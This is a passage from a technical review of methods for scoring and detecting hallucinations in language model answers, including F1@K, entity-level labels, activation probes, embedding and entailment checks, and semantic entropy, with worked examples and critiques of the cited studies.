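Here too, precision and recall describe the answer rather than a detector. F1@K combines them with the same formula as ROUGE-L's F1. With K set to 20, an answer whose only claim is true has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.05 and an F1@K of about 0.1.

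The weakness of F1@K is that its scores depend on which K someone chooses. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 on SAFE's set of prompts with K at 64, but 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but its F1@64 was only 73.5. A response with that precision would need about 39 supported claims to get that score, so the model lost points mainly for being brief. Even a K of 64 is too high for a question like when Marie Curie won the chemistry prize, which needs only one claim. F1@K also doesn't stop padding, because true but unnecessary claims raise both recall and precision.

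As a simpler safeguard, Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. Amatya and colleagues recommend the same, plus scores that account for relevance.

### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims separately can miss a false impression that they create together. Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. Pierre Curie shared a Nobel Prize with her." Each sentence is true, because the couple shared the physics prize in 1903. But many readers will conclude that Pierre shared the 1911 chemistry prize, even though he died in 1906. A program will catch the error only if its rewriting step turns "a Nobel Prize" into "the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry". Reiter's example of the basketball player who scored for the other team has the same structure.

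Omissions can mislead too. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she was restored to it. Each fact is accurate, but the biography doesn't explain how she became queen.

VeriFact, a system from 2025, checks for omissions by comparing an answer with a list of facts it should contain, compiled by people and language models. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger decided against this kind of measure because choosing what belongs on the list introduces more subjectivity. It also wouldn't catch the sentence about Pierre, which omits nothing the reader asked for. To catch that sentence, a person or a model has to read the whole answer and judge what a reader would believe afterwards.

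### Marking the false words

Claim-by-claim scoring rewrites the text, so it doesn't directly show which words were false. *Hallu Entity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) maps the claims back to the original wording. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, "American" is marked true and "December 18, 1949" false. The dataset has 18,785 marked pieces of text from 157 ChatGPT biographies, and about 15% of the pieces are false. The paper calls them entities, although many are ordinary words or phrases.

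The hallucination rate rose over the course of a sentence, from 9% for the first six words to 25% in the middle and 36% for the last six. This resembles the pattern in image captions, and a detector could exploit it in the same way without checking any facts.

Yeh and colleagues tested five detectors that use the probability a model assigns to each word. In biographies where fewer than 10% of the entities were false, the detectors' F1 scores were about 0.2. Flagging every entity would give an F1 of up to 0.18, so the detectors had little advantage in these texts, where errors were hardest to find.

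In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates, places, numbers and citations in long answers. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict those labels as the model writes. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures disagreement between samples.

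At a threshold that flagged 10% of the true entities, this probe caught 72% of the false ones. If 15% of entities were false, as in the ChatGPT biographies, about 44% of its flags would be false alarms. Labelling errors also limit how precisely anyone can measure the probe's performance. In a test with inserted errors, the labelling process missed about a fifth of them and flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

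Obeso and colleagues also asked each model, after it had written a response, whether a particular sentence in that response contained a hallucination. On short trivia answers, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for the two Llama models they tested. On long answers it was only 0.58 to 0.68, and training the models on this task barely helped. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because it left out sentences that mixed true and false entities. The larger model did clearly better than the smaller one, so a 2026 model might do better still, but the experiment doesn't show that.

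Some errors are in the relationship between entities rather than in a single entity. Answer E has the right person, prizes and dates, but the word "jointly" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to detect false relationships between real things, although the labelling process sometimes marked a longer phrase when the error couldn't be traced to a single name or date.

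In another test, the model stopped and abstained whenever the probe's score got too high. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but it answered only 19.1% of the questions, down from 76.1%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and right answers from 21% to 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

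### Two hundred species that don't exist

A benchmark can also give partial credit to whole responses. *Score Calculation*, a page from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test that gave 57 models 200 made-up species names. A model that detects that a name is made up should decline to answer, but some models claim to know the species.

The reported hallucination rates for the same responses depend on which claims count. If only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge count, the rates range from 0–0.5% for the best models to about 65% for the worst. If claims of limited knowledge are also counted, as partial hallucinations, the range becomes 0.5% to 92%.

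A model that claimed limited knowledge of all 200 species would have a rate of 0% by the narrower count and 100% by the broader one. Both counts are defensible, because admitting to limited knowledge is a kind of caution but still implies that an imaginary species is real.

The benchmark's score gives 3 points for declining, 2 for claiming limited knowledge, 1 for intermediate and 0 for extensive, and averages the points. This uses more information than a yes-or-no count, but the average can hide important differences. A model that declines half the time and claims extensive knowledge the other half averages 1.5, as does one that alternates between limited and intermediate claims. The equal steps also make moving from "extensive" to "intermediate" worth as much as moving from "limited" to declining. "Partial" here refers to how much a model claims to know, whereas for answer E it means a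 mixture of true and false claims.

### Weighting errors by severity

FActScore and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of it, give every claim the same weight. Reiter argues that this is too simple for practical use. As the example of the vomiting patient showed, some errors do far more harm than others, so a system with more errors may be preferable if fewer of them are dangerous. A standard method for evaluating machine translation already grades errors by severity, as major, minor or neutral, and a study of tourism texts that Reiter cites grades them by low, medium or high impact on the business.

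Combining such categories into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. Suppose that in 100 medical summaries, system X makes 60 minor errors and no critical ones, while system Y makes 20 minor errors and 10 critical ones. If a minor error counts as 1 penalty point and a critical error as 3, X has 60 points and Y has 50, so Y ranks higher. If a critical error counts as 5, Y has 70 points and X ranks higher. The systems tie when it counts as 4. The error counts can't be used to determine the right weight, which is a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. A hospital and a travel agency would choose different weights, and two doctors might too.

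The number of errors can also depend on how someone analyses the text, as Reiter notes. If a biography includes an invented film and then describes its plot, cast and awards, a grader could count one error or several. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled some claims irrelevant because they depended on an earlier false claim. In the published scores, these claims count against the model just as unsupported ones do, so a single invention can lower the score several times.

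A weighted score may look precise without measuring much. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) combined factual accuracy, coherence and the rate of fabrication into a weighted score for small open-weight models. This score, called HalluScore, is unrelated to the question-answering benchmark of the same name. On held-out validation data, its correlation was only 0.103, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but accounts for about 1% of the variation.

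Counting serious errors separately, as OpenAI did with its column for major incorrect claims, avoids the need for a weight. People still have to agree on what counts as major, but a hospital that cares only about dangerous errors can read just that column.

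## Can embeddings and entailment models see a factual error?

Claim-by-claim scoring still needs a way to compare each claim with the evidence. Embedding and entailment models are common choices because they are usually much smaller and cheaper to run than an LLM judge. They compare meanings instead of spellings, so they can match "elevation" with "relief" in the reference answer, which ROUGE-L misses. But to catch a subtle error, they must also reject "1913" where the source has "1911".

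### Three ways to compare meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers or more. A program compares two such lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each list had only two numbers, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

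Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, turns this into a hallucination score for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents:

embedding score = 1 − highest cosine similarity between the answer and any source document

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, works on tokens instead of whole texts. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. A program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

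precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the highest similarity to a reference token

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest similarity to an answer token

F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE-L. Suppose the reference is "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911" and the answer gives 1913. Suppose also that each word is one token, the seven shared words match perfectly, and the two years have a similarity of 0.9. BERTScore is then 7.9/8, or 0.99. The false answer scores higher here than its 0.875 on ROUGE-L because BERTScore gives partial credit for similar words.

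An entailment model reads a source and a sentence, and estimates the probabilities that the source entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha's version looks for the least supported sentence in the answer:

entailment score = 1 − support for the least supported sentence

A sentence's support is its highest probability of being entailed by any source document. If an answer has two sentences with support of 0.98 and 0.10, its score is 0.90. One unsupported sentence is enough for a high score, even among many true ones, which should help with partial hallucinations.

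SummaC, an entailment measure designed for summaries, had an AUROC of 0.78 for both models in the tests by Janiak and colleagues. That was slightly better than BERTScore but worse than ROUGE-L.

### When one changed word barely registers

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, traces the weakness of embeddings to their training. Many embedding models learn from pairs of related texts to place the two texts in each pair close together. "In 1911 she received the chemistry award" therefore ends up near "She won the chemistry prize in 1911". But a version with the wrong year, 1913, has the same topic, names and structure, so it ends up nearby too. Marín expects "Sydney" and "Canberra" to be almost impossible to tell apart by their embeddings as answers to a question about Australia's capital.

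Negation can have little effect on similarity for the same reason. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that the usual definition of similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation, although people now use it to grade answers. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" in three embedding models. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating a sentence from the pair gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning changed the score less than the harmless edit did.

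*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the correct answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the wrong one gave her 5%. A model passed if its embedding of the correct answer was closer to its embedding of the question. Average accuracy was 54% across all the number formats tested, and exactly 50%, the same as guessing, for four-digit whole numbers. The test left out dates, so the four-digit result only suggests a problem with years. The task also requires working out whether 20% is more than 15%, so a model could fail it even if its embeddings recorded the numbers.

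A detector can work even when false sentences get high similarity scores, as long as true ones score higher. If false sentences scored 0.96 and true ones 0.99, a threshold of 0.98 would separate them. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) checked whether such a threshold existed for a program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their similarity is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. All 56 scored at least 0.83, so the program missed every one.

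Raising the threshold would not have fixed this, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, within the range of the harmful ones. A reversal may change only one word, while a faithful rewrite often changes many. Frias found that no threshold gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones approved) above 0.58. The same problem affects answer grading. A checker in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building AI applications, accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. In Frias's tests, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

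Some embeddings can separate reversals from paraphrases. Frias also wrote paraphrases and reversals that shared about the same proportion of words with the original, so that word overlap alone couldn't separate them. The two best of nine embedding set-ups had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90 on these texts, though each task had only ten pairs of each kind. Even for good models, the best threshold depended on how many words the texts shared, so a fixed threshold lost much of the signal.

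Training data also affects how sensitive embedding models are to negation. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) tested 60 embedding models on sentences with one small change. Most of the models trained on a broad mix of 1.17 billion text pairs rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. Of the models trained on paraphrase and entailment data, which contain many contradictions, all but one very small model reacted strongly to negation. Entailment data made up only 0.24% of the broad mix.

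### Testing detectors on swapped and realistic errors

Sinha measured how these weaknesses affect hallucination detection. The main detector averages the embedding score, the entailment score and a token score, which is the share of the answer's content words that have no close match in the source. To set the threshold, Sinha scored answers known to be false and chose a value that about 5% of them fell below. With 600 false answers, the threshold would be the 31st-lowest score. If new false answers resemble the old ones, the detector should catch about 95% of them.

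This method, called conformal prediction, does not limit how many true answers are flagged, so a program that flagged everything would also meet the target. The useful result is therefore the false positive rate. The last column of the table applies the AUROC formula for a yes-or-no detector to Sinha's figures.

| Test set | Where the false answers came from | False answers caught | True answers flagged | AUROC |
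|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% | 0.98 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, asked to write false answers | 94.5% | 100% | 0.47 |
| RAGTruth | Ordinary output of six models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 0.53 |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50.0% | 0.73 |

With swapped answers, the average score was 0.493 for false answers and 0.110 for true ones, and the two groups didn't overlap. On HaluEval, false answers averaged 0.332 and true ones 0.302, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a random false answer would score higher than a random true one only about 56% of the time. Hedge counting did about as well on short factual answers, though on different data.

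The 95% target was part of the problem, because a few false answers had such low scores that meeting it required a threshold of 0.060. But relaxing the target helped little. When the detector caught 80.6% of HaluEval's false answers, it still flagged 90.2% of the true ones, so it was more likely to flag a true answer than a false one.

Sinha also tried other methods on HaluEval:

| Method | False answers caught | True answers flagged | AUROC |
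|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest embedding model | 94.9% | 100% | 0.47 |
| One entailment model | 94.2% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Two entailment models combined | 93.2% | 57% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge | 67.0% | 7% | 0.80 |
| Embeddings at the judge's catch rate (estimate) | 67% | 78% | 0.45 |

The judge did best, but it missed a third of the false answers. Its 7% isn't directly comparable with the 100% in the first row, because the two methods caught different shares of the false answers. In the last row, which gives a fairer comparison, the difference is still 71 percentage points. Combining two entailment models also helped considerably, which doesn't fit Sinha's conclusion that all these methods fail for the same basic reason.

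### How much weight the result can bear

*The Semantic Illusion* is a preprint by one researcher, and some of its percentages come from very few answers. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 true answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%. On WikiBio, 92% of the 238 biographies count as hallucinated, so at most about 19 were true, and the 50% figure could easily have been much higher or lower. The judge was tested on 200 examples, and an appendix gives its false positive rate as 11% instead of 7%. Most of the embedding tests used a small model, although OpenAI's larger one did no better on HaluEval.

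Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real hallucinations, but they are false answers that ChatGPT was told to write. They also tend to be much longer than the true answers, as Ritika's figures showed. A long false answer that borrows phrases from the source may well have an embedding closer to the source's than a short correct answer such as "2006." does. This could explain why the detector did worse than chance on HaluEval, but it remains a guess because Sinha didn't match the answers for length. RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors arose in ordinary use, and the detector did little better than chance there too.

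In the paper's own averages, false answers scored higher than true ones on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), with a larger gap on WikiBio. This contradicts the paper's claim that the score's direction reverses between the two datasets, with false answers scoring higher only on WikiBio.

Sinha concludes from the contrast between GPT-3's biographies and ChatGPT's answers that embeddings will become less useful as models improve. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks, sources and how the errors arose, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of a better model. A proper test would give several models the same questions and compare their errors. RAGTruth comes closest because it has answers from several model families. The false positive rates on that dataset were nearly equal, at 89% for OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral.

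### Different results on the same dataset

Marín's study is not a direct replication, but it also uses HaluEval, and its embedding scores did far better there. One compares the answer's distance from the question with its distance from the source:

grounding index = angle between answer and question ÷ angle between answer and source

An answer 40 degrees from the question and 30 degrees from the source scores 40/30, or 1.33. A score below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the source, which Marín takes as a sign that the model ignored the source. The average AUROC over five embedding models was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for an entailment model.

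This doesn't show that the index detects false facts, because HaluEval's false answers repeat far more of the question's words than the true ones do, and the index responds to that difference. Marín also got an AUROC of 0.94 from plain cosine similarity between question and answer. In paired tests, the true answer was closer to the question in 88% to 97% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the repeated words, since they should pull the false answers closer.

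To avoid such quirks, Marín had a person with no expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, and matched these false answers to the true ones in length. The true answer was now closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the embedding model. Chance would give 50%.

The detection rate depended heavily on the type of error. It was 88% in subjects like biology but 57% in those like programming. The false answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works described correcting misfolded proteins, which brought in vocabulary from another part of biology and moved the embedding. The false answer about what GROUP BY does in the database language SQL kept the usual form of a technical explanation and got only the function wrong. One person wrote all the false answers, so other people's might be easier or harder to detect.

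On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.37 and the entailment model 0.31, so both tended to rate the false answer above the truthful one. The truthful answers were longer and more hedged than the false ones, which stated the misconception plainly.

Marín's entailment results are weak evidence about how well entailment models check an answer against a source, because on both the 212 questions and TruthfulQA the model compared the answer only with the question. A question about Australia's capital entails neither "Canberra" nor "Sydney", so even a perfect entailment model couldn't choose between them. On separately written test texts, Frias did give an entailment model both versions of an instruction, and its AUROC was still only 0.53, though with 40 examples the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.71.

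### Why swapped answers make detectors look strong

Suppose the question is when Marie Curie won the chemistry prize, and a tester swaps in the answer to another question about Nobel Prizes, "Alexander Fleming, for discovering penicillin". The source about Curie mentions neither Fleming nor penicillin, so a detector can reject the answer as off-topic without checking any fact about Curie. This shortcut doesn't work if the model gives the wrong year, 1913, because that answer is on topic.

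This also explains how the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) can call embedding methods "robust in capturing semantic discrepancies". A change of subject is a semantic discrepancy that embeddings register well. The survey warns that these methods can do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

A threshold chosen on swapped answers can miss most false answers in use. Sinha's threshold was 0.474 for swapped answers and 0.060 for HaluEval. If HaluEval's scores followed bell curves, the 0.474 threshold would catch only about 16% of its false answers, instead of 95%, and flag about 8% of its true ones. A developer who saw so few alarms might conclude that the system rarely hallucinated.

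Errors that a model writes on request are harder to detect than swaps, but they can still leave clues. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector on labelled examples. Its F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on RAGTruth and on their own dataset, Trivia+, both of which contain errors that models made in ordinary use. Part of the drop comes from differences in the share of false answers. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 67% on HaluEval, where half the answers are false, but about 45% on RAGTruth's questions and 52% on Trivia+. The detector could therefore find natural errors, but far less well than its HaluEval result suggested.

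Length is one possible clue. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of true and false answers about financial documents. The false answers averaged 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0. The presence of a digit was much less informative, since 71.1% of false answers and 66.9% of true ones contained one.

Planted errors can also be easier to detect because they interrupt text that is otherwise sound. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) asked models to mark the false words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors but 0.10 on errors that captioning models made themselves, and GPT-5.4 fell from 0.45 to 0.07. The paper still finds planted errors useful for ranking detectors, because models that did better on them also tended to do better on real ones. But a detector's score on planted errors may not predict how many real errors it will catch.

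Training on artificial errors can work too. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for false statements in peer reviews, trained only on errors that a language model had inserted. In a test on 1,161 real reviews, in which people had found 20 hallucinations, it caught all 20, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to the roughly 1,140 other reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were right. An editor could use the flags to decide which reviews to read again, but not as proof of a hallucination.

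Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, classify hallucination datasets by whether the errors arose naturally, were deliberately provoked, or were artificial. They argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the dataset, so scores from two datasets are comparable only if the datasets are sufficiently alike. Perturbation tests, which plant known errors in true answers, therefore need realistic errors.

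### Detectors trained to check support

Newer detectors do better by learning to judge directly whether a source supports a claim. HalluGuard, a small reasoning model from *HalluGuard* (2025), had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on RAGTruth, the same as MiniCheck-7B, a larger specialised model. The corresponding figure for Sinha's combined score on RAGTruth is about 53%, since balanced accuracy equals AUROC for a yes-or-no detector. The gap is large, although the samples differ and Sinha's requirement to catch 95% of false answers may have lowered that figure. Across several test sets, HalluGuard averaged 75.7%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 75.9%, and is small enough to run cheaply.

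Another approach is to give the answer to a separate open-weight model and train a classifier on that model's internal activations. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) tried this with seven models, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest. Each model's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.81 and 0.84, so using a larger model helped little.

The same paper's method outperformed ReDeEP, an earlier detector based on a model's internals, by 6.5 to 10.3 percentage points. That puts ReDeEP's AUROC on RAGTruth at roughly 0.73 to 0.75. Sinha reported that a "ReDeEP style" method flagged every true HaluEval answer, but that method was a simplified imitation tested on a different dataset, so the result is weak evidence against the original.

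Specialised detectors don't always beat a general model. Chen and colleagues found that a simple LLM judge was competitive with trained detectors on answers drawn from source documents. The hallucination rate in a detector's training data can also bias its results. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that a detector trained on RAGTruth, where low hallucination rates are common, marked too little text as false on other data. One trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, marked too much. A developer's estimate of how often a new model hallucinates would therefore depend partly on which dataset the detector was trained on.

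## Does disagreement between sampled answers reveal an invention?

Embedding and entailment models need a source or a reference to compare an answer with, and many questions come without either. Another option is to ask the model the same question several times. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model guessing at a date may give a different one each time, while a model that has learned the date will tend to repeat it. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 used the simplest form of this idea, with two answers per question.

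### Entropy over meanings

Counting different wordings would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, changing only the random seed.
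2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if an entailment model finds that, given the question, each follows from the other. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

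Suppose the question is when Marie Curie won the chemistry prize, and six answers give 1911, three give 1913 and one gives 1903. Then

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers give the maximum of ln 10, about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they all say 1911 or all say 1913.

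This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and the two performed about equally well. Both score the question rather than a particular answer, so in the example the score is 0.90 whether the user sees the correct 1911 or the wrong 1913.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with something irrelevant such as the random seed. This is narrower than the usual sense, an invented detail that sounds right. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If a model invented the same treatise by Marie Curie in every sample, that would be a confabulation in the usual sense but not in theirs.

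### The 2024 results

The original tests used six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, from trivia to biomedicine. Three of the sets were also commonly used to test reading or search, but the researchers withheld any source passages because the models made too few errors when given them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed over exact wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal values scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training examples.

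The tests counted every wrong answer as an error to catch, including those a model repeated in every sample. The 0.790 figure therefore understates how well the method detects arbitrary errors, but it is more useful to someone who wants to catch all errors. It comes from tests on 2023 models answering from memory, so it is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a 2026 model with a search tool.

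### When true answers disagree

A score can be high even when every answer is correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking how many people sit on the jury in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction, so a model might give a different correct answer each time. The same can happen with open-ended requests. If a user asks for the name of any Nobel laureate in physics, ten different correct names would score 2.30, the highest possible value.

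The grouping step can also split answers that don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. If five of ten answers gave the full date and the other five gave only the year, the score would be 0.69.

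For biographies, the researchers relaxed the rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it could also group answers that contradict each other. If the first answer in a group is "1998", both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" match it.

### Checking a long answer

A biography contains many claims, and two versions of it may differ just because one covers the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4, which had written the biography, then answered each question three times. They computed the semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the six questions.

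On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, 45 of them false, the method clearly outperformed asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Writing good questions was the hardest step and caused most of the method's errors. The method also includes a small keyword score. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so if more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear", the program set the entropy to its maximum.

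SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, is more direct. It samples several complete responses to the original prompt and compares each sentence of the main response with all of them. In one version, an entailment model estimates whether each sample contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. If four out of five samples clearly contradicted "She won the chemistry prize in 1913" and the fifth agreed, the score would be about 0.8. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in its sentences in much the same way. A sample that never mentions the chemistry prize provides no evidence about the sentence, a problem that Farquhar and colleagues' questions were meant to solve.

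*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims by sorting 25 samples into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy of these three groups. If all 25 samples contradict a claim, they form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 supported it. SelfCheckGPT would give the contradicted claim a score close to 1, so it is the safer choice when the main response is an outlier.

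### Embeddings in place of entailment

An entailment model has to read the answers in pairs, which takes time, and grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about each pair. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, use embeddings instead. EGKE converts the distance between two answers' embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

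The setting σ determines how close two answers must be to count as similar. Sankalpana and colleagues chose 0.1, which is strict. For embeddings of length 1, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.995 scores 0.61, but a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.96 scores only 0.02. The program then treats the answers as a network, with these scores as the strengths of the links. It builds a matrix that describes how heat would spread through the network and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues. The entropy is low if all the answers are close together and rises as they spread out.

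EGKE had an average AUROC of 0.793 over six 7-billion-parameter models and five question sets, while the published results for semantic entropy on the same data average 0.792. EGKE avoids the pairwise comparisons with no apparent loss overall. On arithmetic word problems, however, it did worse than semantic entropy for all six models, by 0.025 on average. These differences are small but consistent with the weakness of embeddings with numbers.

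The tie may also make EGKE look better than it is, because Sankalpana and colleagues tried seven values of σ on all the datasets and kept the best one. They mention no separate data for tuning. With σ at 0.2, the average falls to 0.769, a much larger change than the gap between the two methods.

Embeddings work less well with a fixed threshold. Pawar and colleagues grouped two answers together if their cosine similarity was above a value between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the dataset. When GPT-5.4 read the amounts on handwritten cheques, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500, the same as giving every cheque a score of 0. An entropy that used the same embeddings without a threshold reached 0.774. The samples evidently differed, but a wrong digit changes an embedding so little that the threshold hid the difference. Removing the threshold wasn't reliably better. With GPT-4.1 mini, an older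 model, the AUROC without it was only 0.581.

### Comparisons with newer detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors under the same conditions, with five samples per question for the methods that need them. The table shows average AUROCs on eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
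| Shared wording between samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy came last in the table for every model, even behind a measure that compares the wording of the samples and ignores their meaning. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, had the advantage of labelled examples from each dataset, but perplexity used no labelled examples and requires only one answer.

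These results are hard to reconcile with those of Janiak and colleagues, in which semantic entropy beat perplexity for Mistral and roughly matched it for Llama. Li and colleagues used half as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues, and their question-answering average includes multiple-choice and reading tests. It is also unclear why semantic entropy probes, which are trained to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, scored 0.810 on Llama 3.1 8B in Li and colleagues' tests when semantic entropy itself scored only 0.625. Five samples may have given a noisy estimate, or the probes may have picked up other signs of error. The benchmark is good evidence that semantic entropy can do badly in a standard set-up, but weaker evidence that the idea itself is inferior.

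Results are also mixed on GPT-5.4, a newer commercial model. Pawar and colleagues' version of semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven datasets, while a score that measures how much the model's average word probability varies between samples had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.81. Across all four models in the study, a classifier that combined both kinds of signal did best most often, in 11 of 26 comparisons. However, the datasets had at most 200 questions each, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

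Sampling also takes more computation than reading probabilities from a single answer. Ten samples mean ten extra answers per question, plus 18 entailment checks if all the answers match and up to 90 if none do. The biography method takes even more. It needs almost 130 short answers to check one paragraph, based on about seven claims per biography, six questions per claim and three answers per question. EGKE removes the entailment checks but not the sampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) names probes as an alternative that takes less computation, but they require access to the model's internals. Taking more samples may not help much. Pawar and colleagues tried six sample sizes from 3 to 20, and ten gave the best average result.

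### Ten identical wrong answers

The most serious failure occurs when a model repeats the same false answer in every sample. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B answered each SQuAD question ten times, and all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. That share would presumably be higher if answers that differed only in wording also counted as identical.

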